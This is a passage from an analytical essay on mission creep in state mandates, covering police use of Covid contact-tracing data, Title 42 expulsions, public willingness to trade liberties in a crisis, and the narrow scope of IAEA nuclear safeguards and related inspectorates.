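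Between 2021 and 2026 the number of profiles taken from people rose by 37 percent, assuming the latest total includes arrestees, as it seems to. The number of investigations aided per crime-scene profile hardly changed. One explanation is that the people added recently, many of them detained immigrants, were less likely to have committed the crimes that police test for. Another is that some of them will match crimes they commit years from now. The totals aren't enough to separate these explanations, because the FBI doesn't say which agency contributed each profile.

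Published counts also give little information about who is in the databases. Pryor and colleagues had to rely on an earlier study whose researchers asked all 50 states for the race and sex of people in their databases and got answers from seven. In Britain, where the government publishes such figures, about 7 percent of profiles in 2014 came from people whom police recorded as Black, more than double the Black share of the population. The disparity reflects whom police arrest as well as who commits crimes.

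Studies of changes in the law give supporters of the databases better evidence on crime than the match counts do. The economist Jennifer Doleac (2017), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, used the timing of state laws that expanded American databases and found that the databases deterred the offenders they covered and reduced crime. In 2005 Denmark began sampling far more of the people it charged, and Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021) estimated that being on the database reduced reoffending within a year by up to 42 percent. These effects are large, but the people in both studies had been charged with or convicted of crimes, so the results may not apply to detained immigrants whom nobody has accused of a crime.

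## Pandemic tracing systems and public consent

DNA databases grew over decades, under different laws and for different crimes, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one design. Covid-19 allows a closer comparison, because in 2020 many governments responded to the same virus by building systems to find the people each patient might have infected. These systems varied in how much they gave the authorities, from a list of names to almost nothing. The comparison is not an experiment, because governments chose their own designs, and those that cared most about privacy may also have had the most restrained police.

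### Two ways to trace a contact

TraceTogether, which Singapore launched in March 2020, was a centralised system. When someone signed up, the health ministry's server linked their phone number to temporary codes that only the ministry could decipher. Phones that came near each other exchanged codes by Bluetooth, and each kept a log for 25 days. If a user tested positive, contact tracers had them upload the log. The server turned the codes back into phone numbers, and the tracers called their owners.

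Apple and Google released a decentralised system that May. Each phone generates a random key every day, derives from it a code that changes every 10 to 20 minutes, and broadcasts that code. It stores the codes it receives for 14 days. A user who tests positive can choose to upload their daily keys. Every other phone regularly downloads the keys of newly infected users, works out which codes those keys would have produced, and looks for them in its log. If it finds a long enough contact, the phone warns its owner.

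Suppose a woman eats in a restaurant with 30 other people and tests positive a few days later. If they all use TraceTogether, the ministry learns who the 30 were, whereas if they all use the Apple and Google system, the server receives up to 14 random keys from her phone and the other phones detect the match themselves.

Many governments also asked people to check in at restaurants and shops by scanning a code. These systems recorded who had been where and when, information that detectives could use to find witnesses.

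### A promise in Singapore

From at least mid-2020, several ministers gave blanket assurances that officials would use TraceTogether data only to trace Covid-19 cases, an opposition member recalled in a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021). On 4 January 2021 the government told Parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. In the speech *TraceTogether and police investigations*, Giam (2021), another opposition member, recalled having thought this answer unlikely because it would cause a public outcry.

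The police already had the legal power to obtain the app's data, because the Criminal Procedure Code, which predates the app, lets them order people to hand over material relevant to an investigation. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for TraceTogether, admitted that he had forgotten about the code when he gave his assurances. He also told Parliament that the app was "fundamentally privacy-protecting by design", according to Mothership (2021), since it recorded who had been near whom and not where they were. The app did leave out location, but a list of someone's contacts is useful to police even without it.

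Singapore's Parliament passed a law within a month. *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2021) says the law let police use the data only for seven categories of serious offense, including murder, kidnapping, terrorism, rape and drug crimes that carry the death penalty. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. The limits overrode other laws, so police could not use the Criminal Procedure Code to get around them. Prosecutors could not use the data for a minor crime uncovered during an investigation into a serious one, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021).

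Police access to Singapore's tracing data was mission creep under the two-step test until February 2021, because ministers had stated one purpose and nobody had openly decided on another. The law then created a new mandate, wider than the ministers' promise but narrower than the power police already had. In September 2021 the Ministry of Home Affairs told Parliament that police had not accessed any tracing data between February and August. This suggests restraint, although police had made little use of the data before the law either, and the only case the government had disclosed was a murder investigation.

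### Check-in data in Germany and Australia

Germany used both kinds of system at once. The government's app used the Apple and Google design, while many restaurants used Luca, a private check-in app. The Local (2022) reports that Luca recorded each guest's full name, address and phone number and the length of their visit.

In November 2021 a man fell while leaving a restaurant in Mainz and later died. Police looking for witnesses asked the local health office for data from the Luca contact-tracing app and got details of 21 people. A venue's records could normally be unlocked only to trace an infection. According to Murphy's *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022), the office reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant. The state's data protection commissioner, LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, announced in *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App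 durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022) that it had opened proceedings.

German law already barred police from using contact-tracing data when police in Mainz obtained a guest list from the Luca app. Reuters had reported in 2020 that police were using the paper guest lists that restaurants had to keep, and in November of that year the federal parliament limited such data to infection control. Luca's encryption was supposed to enforce the rule by requiring both the venue and the health office to unlock the records. It failed in Mainz because the health office could fake the event that justified unlocking them. 9to5Mac points out that nobody could have abused the government's own app in the same way, because it held no locations.

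Western Australia launched a check-in app, SafeWA, in November 2020. Australian Times quotes the state's premier, Mark McGowan, as promising that the data would "only be accessible by authorised Department of Health contact tracing personnel". Police nevertheless used it to look for witnesses to the murder of a motorcycle gang leader. ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times* reports that in June 2021, after the access became public, the state government introduced a law to keep police from using the data. McGowan said he had first tried to get the police to stop voluntarily, but they replied that the access was lawful.

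Australia's federal app, COVIDSafe, was centralised but had stronger legal protection. In May 2020 the federal parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use the app's data for almost anything except contact tracing. That law did not cover the states' check-in apps. In Singapore and Western Australia, promises by a minister and a premier respectively did not protect tracing data from existing general police powers.

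### A security service that traced patients

In March 2020 the Israeli government ordered the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to use its counterterrorism phone surveillance to find people who had been near Covid-19 patients. The system matched patients' locations against those of other phones nearby (Lubell 2021), and people it identified received text messages telling them to quarantine. The tracking required no app, and people could not decline it.

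The law governing the Shin Bet let the government give it extra tasks to protect essential national security interests, with the approval of a parliamentary committee. On 26 April 2020, in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister*, the Supreme Court of Israel ruled that the agency's COVID-19 tracking could continue only if parliament itself authorized it. By two votes to one, the judges also required a special procedure before the health ministry could pass on the identities of infected journalists, according to the Library of Congress (2020). Chachko (2020), in *The Israeli Supreme Court Checks COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance*, thought the decision remarkable because the court was willing to stop a major safety program during an emergency.

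In July 2020 Israel's parliament passed a law that made the tracking a new mandate for the Shin Bet. The need for it then shrank. The Jerusalem Post reports that the agency's share of contact tracing fell from between 40 and 60 percent to about 10 percent, and that in December ministers promised to track only patients who did not cooperate with human tracers. On 1 March 2021 the court made that limit binding, partly because vaccination and ordinary tracing were succeeding, according to the New Israel Fund, an advocacy group. Justice Anat Baron would have ended the tracking entirely.

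The Shin Bet does not seem to have sought this work. Its director, Nadav Argaman, reportedly told ministers in 2020 that he did not want to continue it, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu pressed for it. This fits Wilson's account of reluctant agencies. Justice Isaac Amit worried about the effect on the service's main work, warning that exposing its tools and their limitations could harm its activities against terrorism, according to Ynetnews.

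When the Omicron variant appeared in November 2021, the government used emergency regulations to bring back phone tracking of suspected carriers, then dropped it within about a week.

### Red codes for bank customers

China's health codes recorded people's risk of infection and controlled where they could go. An app showed each person a colored code. A red code, meant for infected people and their close contacts, barred its holder from public transport and most public places.

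In April 2022 several small banks in Henan province froze withdrawals, and hundreds of customers traveled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their savings. In June their health codes turned red. Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* reports that 1,317 customers received red codes, 446 of them in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that someone had sent them. This suggests the system was checking people against a list of the banks' customers.

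Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China's Health Code System* (2022) reports that Feng Xianbin, a senior official on the city's political and legal affairs commission, which oversees policing, decided to give customers red codes. The authorities punished him, three other officials and a data company executive. Two days later the National Health Commission said that changing codes for reasons other than epidemic control was absolutely forbidden, according to Global Times' *Changing people's health codes for reasons other than epidemic control forbidden* (2022). Sixth Tone found that some customers were still getting red codes the next month.

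By the two-step test, this is the clearest case of mission creep in the pandemic. Officials used a health power to stop a protest, and the national authority disowned the change. The customers could tell that their codes had been misused because the codes were red and they were not infected, but people whose names police had looked up in a tracing database would have had no such sign.

### What privacy cost

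The Apple and Google design limited an enforcer's information rather than its authority. The server never held a record of who had met whom, so neither a court order nor a dishonest health officer could extract a list of contacts from it. The protection was incomplete because police who seized a phone might get something from its log. In 2021 the research firm AppCensus also found that Android phones were writing some of the contact-tracing codes to system logs that certain preinstalled apps could read.

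Health officials lost information too. They could not call the people the app had warned, check whether they stayed at home or see if thirty cases came from the same restaurant. Singapore's government said that TraceTogether and its other digital tools had shortened contact tracing from four days to less than one and a half. Faster tracing is an advantage of the centralised design, though the figure also reflects check-in records and more experienced staff.

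The decentralised systems nevertheless seem to have prevented many infections. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant et al., 2021) examined the app's use in England and Wales from late September to the end of December 2020, when it had about 16.5 million regular users and sent about 1.7 million warnings. Modelling the effect of the warnings gave an estimate of 284,000 cases prevented, and comparing neighbouring areas with different levels of app use gave an estimate of 594,000. The second estimate could also reflect other differences between the areas, such as how careful people were. Even the lower estimate is large for a system that gave the government almost no personal data.

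Storing contacts centrally did not ensure that an app was useful. Australia's COVIDSafe found only 17 close contacts whom human tracers had missed, and the government closed it in August 2022. Such apps struggled partly because iPhones restricted Bluetooth for apps running in the background, and Apple lifted the restriction only for apps that used the decentralised system. In a trial on the Isle of Wight, Britain's first app, which was centralised, detected about 4 percent of nearby iPhones, and the government abandoned it in June 2020. Singapore avoided the problem by handing out small Bluetooth tokens. In much of the world, Apple and Google thus decided how much governments could learn, without a vote by any legislature.

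### Which systems closed

Most of the tracing systems ended. In February 2023 Singapore shut down TraceTogether and said it had deleted the identifiable data, as the law passed two years earlier required, except for records police were keeping from the murder case. Britain closed its app that April, and Germany's stopped sending warnings at the end of the month. German states had let their contracts for the Luca app lapse in 2022, and the company turned it into a payment app.

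China took its national travel-tracking app offline in December 2022, days after it abandoned its strict Covid policy. The city of Wuxi announced the following March that it had destroyed a billion pieces of personal data. Outsiders can't easily verify such claims, because copying a database leaves no public trace. The Apple and Google design largely avoids this problem, since each phone deletes its own log after two weeks.

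These closures are evidence against the theory of one more use, under which governments should have kept such cheap and detailed data. But tracing apps were unusual because they stopped working once people deleted them, whereas DNA databases don't need continued cooperation from the people in them.

### An expulsion order that outlasted the lockdowns

In the United States, a public health order lasted much longer than most other pandemic restrictions and became a tool of immigration control. Title 42, the public health title of US law, includes a 1944 provision that lets the government suspend the entry of people who might bring in a disease. In March 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used it to let border agents expel migrants immediately, usually without hearing their asylum claims. The Trump administration had considered such an order before the pandemic, but cabinet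 secretaries resisted because it lacked a health justification, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Title 42 Postmortem*. The order revived a shelved plan of the kind Higgs describes.

Agents carried out more than 2,960,000 expulsions before the policy ended on 11 May 2023. Another common total, 2.8 million, covers only the border with Mexico. Both totals count expulsions, not people, and many migrants tried again because an expulsion carried no further penalty. In fiscal 2021, 27 percent of Border Patrol encounters involved someone agents had already met in the previous year, up from 7 percent in 2019.

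| Month | Encounters with migrants | Expulsions | Share expelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 52,000 | 7,200 | 14% |
| May 2021 | 198,500 | 113,800 | 57% |
| April 2023 | 276,000 | 87,200 | 32% |

President Biden had promised to end the policy, but his administration kept it and carried out more expulsions than Trump's. By March 2022 other Covid restrictions had been disappearing for months, as The New Republic's *Biden May Finally End a Brutal, Trump-Era Immigration Policy* noted. The administration announced in April that it would end the expulsions, and Republican-led states sued to keep the order. The Supreme Court left it in place that December while the litigation continued. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that courts should not prolong a measure designed for one emergency because politicians had failed to deal with another.

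His objection is close to the first step of the test. By 2022 the order's supporters mostly defended it as a way to limit migration, a purpose the 1944 provision does not mention. It also saved border agents time, because an expulsion took about 15 minutes to process, while processing a migrant under ordinary immigration law took between 30 minutes and several hours. The order had no fixed end date, so officials had to decide to lift it, and whoever did would be blamed for any rise in crossings.

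The government used the same power again in May 2026, during an Ebola outbreak. CDC's *Order Suspending the Right to Introduce Certain Persons* (2026) took effect for 30 days, and the agency has renewed the restrictions repeatedly. The version issued in November runs until 10 December 2026 and covers foreigners who have been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. A separate rule lets the government include permanent residents, who were previously exempt. Hindustan Times' *US extends public health rule allowing entry restrictions on green card holders* (2026) reports that the CDC has extended that rule until May 2027.

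The Ebola order follows the threat more closely than the Covid order did. Its 21-day period matches the longest usual incubation period of the disease, whereas KFF's *New Ebola Quarantine Rule Bars Entry of Noncitizens* (2026) notes that the Covid restrictions mainly targeted asylum seekers and undocumented migrants at land borders. Physicians for Human Rights' *Trump Administration’s Use of “Title 42” Following Ebola Outbreak* calls both orders immigration enforcement in disguise and points out that the World Health Organization does not recommend blanket travel bans against Ebola. One test of the Ebola order's purpose will be whether its renewals stop when the outbreak ends.

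### What people say they would give up

Powers like these depend partly on public consent, and the pandemic let researchers measure how that consent changes with fear. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. One survey covered about 1,000 people a week in each of 13 countries from March 2020 to January 2021. A second asked 13,352 people in seven countries more detailed questions in the spring of 2020. At the start of the pandemic, 77 percent of respondents were willing to sacrifice some of their own rights during such a crisis, with the highest share in China and the lowest in Japan.

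Worried people were more willing to give up rights and privacy, but worry and willingness might have a common cause, such as trust in government. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in six of the seven countries. They showed a random half of respondents how fast infections can multiply, how hospitals can be overwhelmed and how distancing helps, and used the resulting rise in worry to estimate the effect of worry itself. An increase in worry of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average person and someone more worried than five in six people, raised the share willing to sacrifice their own rights by 16 percentage points, the share willing to relax privacy protections by 20 points, and interest in downloading a tracing app by 22 points.

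These effects are extrapolations, because the information raised worry by only 0.13 standard deviations. Seeing it made people about 2 points more willing to give up their rights (0.13 × 16). The 16-point estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 31. A second method, which used weekly changes in local Covid-19 deaths in the larger survey, gave 10.5 points for people's own rights, 13 for privacy and 23 for suspending democratic procedures. The finding is more credible because two quite different methods agree on its direction.

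Between March and mid-June 2020, as cases and worry declined, the public's willingness to give up rights fell by up to a fifth of a standard deviation. Even so, laws and orders passed while people were frightened could stay in force. Alsan and colleagues conclude that governments need safeguards to ensure that they lift restrictions afterwards.

The detailed survey also asked respondents how many lives a policy would have to save, out of every 100 people who would otherwise die, before they would support it. Among those who had not seen the information, the average answer was 49 for phone tracking of infected people and 55 for tracking of everyone, far more than a simple expected-lives calculation would require. Yet 58 percent of the same group agreed in general terms to relax privacy protections during the crisis, so a politician could find support for either position depending on the question.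 The general questions specified "a crisis like the current one", so people who said yes had not agreed to let police use the data to find witnesses or to let the measures outlast the pandemic.

Consent was uneven within countries. The poorest quarter of respondents were 14 points less willing to give up rights than the richest quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver 2004) found the same racial gap in a survey of Americans soon after the September 11 attacks. It also found that people who distrusted the federal government were reluctant to trade liberties for security, however threatened they felt. Average support for a security power can therefore hide opposition among the people who expect it to be used against them.

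It is less clear whether people care how a tracing system is designed. Horvath, Banducci and James (2020), in *Citizens' Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps*, asked people in Britain to choose between pairs of imaginary apps with different privacy features. Respondents preferred a centralised app run by the National Health Service to a decentralised one, and reminding some of them about data breaches made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that trust in the health service outweighed privacy concerns. They ran the study before the public knew that police in Singapore could use TraceTogether data, and the reminder covered unauthorized access and theft, not police requests.

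## Nuclear safeguards as a narrow mandate

Nuclear safeguards have kept fairly close to one purpose for more than half a century, while the Apple and Google tracing apps kept to one purpose for about three years, until governments closed them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) enter some of the most sensitive plants in the world to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. No government has also given them the job of catching ordinary criminals. The inspectors have missed several secret weapons programs.

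### How inspectors count plutonium

The Agency's founding Statute of 1957 gave it two tasks, to spread the benefits of nuclear energy and to ensure that its help did not further any military purpose. The tasks go together because peaceful nuclear technology is so close to the technology for making weapons material, according to a 1960s rulebook reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Under early agreements, inspectors checked particular items, such as a reactor that one country had sold to another. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that India, Israel and Pakistan still have such agreements.

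The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the model for these agreements, INFCIRC/153, as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*. It provides for safeguards "for the exclusive purpose of verifying that such material is not diverted" to nuclear explosives. This purpose is narrower than the older rule against any military use. For example, a state may take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a submarine if it first makes arrangements with the IAEA.

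Other clauses limit the methods. Inspectors may ask only for the information they need, they must protect commercial secrets, and a state can turn down individual inspectors. The model agreement also caps inspection time. At a plant that processes plutonium, routine inspections may take up to 30 × √E person-days a year, where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. The cap is about 2,680 person-days for 8,000 kg, and it only doubles when E quadruples.

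The basic method is bookkeeping. A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 580 kg has 20 kg missing on paper. That material may be stuck in pipes, it may have been taken, or it may never have existed because of a measurement error. Inspectors check the books against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits.

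The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material matters. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes it as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The Agency sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they are not the smallest amounts that could explode.

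Inspectors also have to detect the diversion of nuclear material in time. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the Agency's assumption that a cheating state has already built and tested everything else a bomb needs. Detection should therefore take no longer than the state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. In practice the goal is to detect diversion within about one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. The Agency may accept longer times in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

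These goals are very hard to meet at a large plant. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, and the yearly balance has a measurement error of 1 percent, which is 80 kg or ten significant quantities. If 80 kg is one standard deviation and the Agency accepts a false alarm in one year out of twenty, it will investigate only discrepancies above about 130 kg. A thief would have to take about 260 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities, for the Agency to have a 95 percent chance of noticing from the accounts alone.

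Calculating the material balance every month would lower the smallest detectable loss to about 22 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities. But a thief who took a little each month could stay below the threshold for longer. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its smaller Tokai plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected over about 25 years, though officials later attributed most of the gap to waste and radioactive decay. The Agency relies heavily on cameras, seals and inspectors who stay on site at such plants.

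### Iraq's secret program and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with sweeping powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret program to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors, who checked only what Iraq declared, had never entered.

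The Agency's 35-nation Board of Governors responded in 1992 by reaffirming that the Agency could demand "special inspections" of undeclared places. The Agency demanded one in North Korea the next year, and North Korea refused.

In May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a second, voluntary agreement with each state. States that sign must also report on their uranium mines, their fuel-cycle research and the factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples, because enrichment leaves traces of uranium that are hard to clean away. The protocol forbids inspectors to check this information "mechanistically or systematically", and lets a state shroud equipment unrelated to the inspection. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have not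 signed.

Under the two-step test, the Additional Protocol was a new mandate because the Board approved it publicly and each state decided separately whether to accept it. The purpose of safeguards did not change, but their targets and methods expanded considerably.

### The quarrel over the state-level concept

The Agency once applied much the same checks to every plant of a given type. Under its "state-level concept", staff instead assess a country as a whole, map the routes by which it could obtain enough material for a bomb, and concentrate on the most plausible ones. A country with an enrichment plant might use it to make weapons-grade uranium, while a country with one small research reactor would first have to build other facilities in secret, so the two need different checks.

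Staff had worked on the idea for years before it became a public dispute. From 2012 Russia led the objections, complaining that the Board had never approved it and that staff would judge countries subjectively, perhaps using intelligence from those countries' rivals. The Agency's director general responded with reports in 2013 and 2014, promising that the concept created no new rights or obligations and that staff would rely on objective technical factors. The Board took note of the second report but did not vote to approve the concept. The Agency has kept using it, and IAEA (2022) notes "a greater emphasis on 'State as a whole' considerations" in the new edition of its safeguards glossary.

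This change comes closer to mission creep than any other in safeguards. Officials changed how they used their powers, and open debate came only after member states complained. The defense is that the new approach mostly redistributes inspections that states had already accepted, and a country that disagrees can still refuse anything its agreement doesn't require.

### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

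In 1991 the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to get rid of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the Agency dealt with the nuclear program. UNSCOM depended on governments for experts, aircraft and intelligence. The Iraqi units that hid weapons and documents from inspectors also guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspectors began secretly intercepting those units' communications to learn how the hiding worked, and the information they collected could also help someone find Hussein.

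In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and many of their targets were Hussein's security and guard units rather than weapons sites. Early the next year, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's inspections for its own purposes and had put eavesdropping equipment into the commission's remote monitoring system without telling the commission's leaders.

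Using the inspections to let one Council member spy on the Iraqi government was clear mission creep, since the Council had authorized only disarmament. The inspectors' sponsors widened the mandate, so a rule that applied only to the inspectors could not have prevented it. The spying did lasting damage. Iraq kept UN weapons inspectors out for almost four years, and the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose staff worked for the UN. Hans Blix, who led it, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give any in return.

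### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had not explained nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to the Board dated 4 June 2026, sets out what followed:

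- The Agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.
- In September Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, agreed with Iran's foreign minister in Cairo on procedures for bringing inspectors back.
- On 20 November the Board demanded regular reports on Iran's uranium, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.
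- On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped once more.

Since those attacks, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The Agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran has declared at Isfahan. It also cannot say what happened to the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent that it estimates Iran held in June 2025. That uranium contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) covers the Agency's confidential report of 13 November. Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site that published a Persian text of that report, correctly stresses that failing to verify the uranium doesn't prove that Iran diverted it. However, the purpose of safeguards is to verify such material.

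The Agency's job in Iran has also grown. In 2025 the UN reimposed Security Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010 that order Iran to stop enriching uranium, and the Board asked the Agency to report on whether Iran was complying. Iran's safeguards agreement allows enrichment that Iran declares, so the Agency is now checking for conduct that the agreement alone would permit. The Board gave these instructions openly, though Russia and China dispute them.

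On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that a similar report in 2006 led to a series of sanctions, but that Russia and China, which can veto new ones, opposed this resolution. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites by 19 November.

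Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the Agency could not demand inspections of sites under attack while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the bombing that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but Iran wants a formal condemnation. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran also claims Grossi passed sensitive information about its facilities to the United States and Israel, and that inspections during a war would gather intelligence for more attacks. The claim about Grossi is unproven, but the worry about inspections is reasonable even if the Agency behaves perfectly, because an accurate public report on where uranium is stored would help anyone planning to bomb it.

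### Chemical weapons and tsunami warnings

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the 1997 ban on these weapons, took on the task of identifying who had used them, which governments had at first kept from it. Its inspectors investigating reported attacks in Syria could determine only whether a chemical weapon had been used. A separate body set up with the UN named perpetrators until Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017.

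In June 2018 Britain and its allies called a special conference of the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2020 its new team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three such attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017.

By the two-step test this was a new mandate. Russia and Syria argued that naming culprits went beyond the treaty and so needed an amendment, which fails if a single member votes against it. Supporters answered that a ban on chemical weapons means little if nobody may say who broke it. The proposal was put to the conference as a decision, which needs two thirds of the votes cast, and it passed comfortably, so Syria came under a power that it had voted against.

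The network built to detect nuclear tests gained other uses with little opposition. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its preparatory organization runs hundreds of stations that record earthquakes, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people, the member states agreed to send the network's data to tsunami warning centers. In 2017 its underwater microphones detected a sound that came from near the last known position of a missing Argentine submarine.

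This is function creep only in the loosest sense, because the member states decided openly, the treaty leaves room for scientific exchange of data, and earthquake data don't intrude on anyone's privacy. It does support the theory of one more use, since the stations already existed and the data were valuable to other people.

### Why safeguards stayed narrow

Safeguards seem to have been narrow partly because records of nuclear material are of little use to outsiders. A fuel plant's plutonium balance doesn't help police investigate a burglary, and tax offices have little use for it. Where the information did interest others, as with the intercepts in Iraq and the seismic data, they obtained it. The Additional Protocol weakens this protection because lists of research projects and equipment factories are much more interesting to foreign governments and competitors.

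The need for state consent limited the Agency's efforts to gain more access, because the Agency had to persuade countries one at a time to sign the Additional Protocol. But consent limits only what the Agency can demand on its own authority. The Security Council imposed much wider inspections on Iraq after the Gulf War and extra checks on Iran. A state can also withdraw its consent, as North Korea did when it left the NPT in 2003.

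The Agency has no power to punish anyone. Inspectors who find a discrepancy report it to the director general, who reports to the Board, which may refer the matter to the Security Council. An IAEA booklet describes the job as giving the world "credible assurance". Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act, by contrast, was useful in drug cases because the officers who searched could also arrest and prosecute. The safeguards record is therefore good evidence that a body which only detects can stay narrow, but much weaker evidence about a body that also stops people, as preventive policing would require.

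Unlike most bodies that guard against rare events, the Agency also has something to show for its work. Every year it publishes conclusions about whether each country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, covering 190 states for 2024. Member governments see results even when inspectors catch nobody, so the Agency has less need to look for ordinary cases.

Rivalry on the Board has slowed changes but has not always prevented them. Russia's complaints forced the director general to explain the state-level concept. In November 2025 the Russian Federation (2025) told the Board that the latest report on Iran contained no request for new instructions or a resolution, but the Board passed a resolution the next day. The vote on chemical weapons also shows that a determined majority can widen a mandate over a great power's objection. A body in which every member had a veto would resist such changes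 more, but it could not have responded to Iraq's secret program.

A tight budget leaves little money for side projects, and according to an IAEA text, funding for safeguards "has not kept pace" with demand. But scarcity can also give donors influence, because governments that pay separately for particular tasks can steer an agency toward them without changing its mandate. According to IAEA (2025), checks in Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal and its Additional Protocol cost about €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions.

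There are too few international inspectorates to separate these explanations properly. Lack of power and lack of outside interest look more important than rivalry among member states or a small budget, because the chemical weapons inspectors' mandate widened despite both.

### What narrowness cost

Bookkeeping can detect the loss of declared material but not an undeclared plant. Iraq's program came to light after a war. An exile group publicized Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, Libya gave up its program in 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States, and Israel bombed an undeclared Syrian reactor in 2007. The Agency's main success was in North Korea, where its samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused the special inspection that followed and tested a bomb in 2006.

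None of these countries had the Additional Protocol in force when its secret work began, so their cases offer little evidence of how well the wider tools would have worked. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared material there until Iran applies it again.

Governments that want more can instead supply intelligence. In 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly pointed to a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, and inspectors later found traces of uranium there. The tip's value supports the Agency's case for accepting outside information, while its origin with Iran's enemy supports Russia's concern about the practice.

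Even a confirmed breach leads to action only if governments agree. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* notes that safeguards non-compliance has no agreed definition. The Board decides each case by vote, so members' politics can influence the decision. It has reported six countries to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran. In Iran's case, two governments took enforcement into their own hands, and the Agency lost track of the uranium it had been measuring.

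### The view that the mandate did widen

Critics can fairly argue that safeguards look narrow only when compared with police databases. The purpose of safeguards has barely shifted, but the other three parts of their mandate have changed.

| Part of the mandate | Early 1970s | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Verify that states do not divert material to nuclear explosives | The same, with extra tasks from the Security Council in Iran |
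| Targets | In practice, declared material at declared plants | The state as a whole, including mines, research and equipment factories where it has accepted the Additional Protocol |
| Methods | Books, measurements, seals and cameras | Also environmental samples, satellite images, trade data and governments' intelligence |
| Duration | The NPT was to run for 25 years | Indefinite, by a decision of its members in 1995 |

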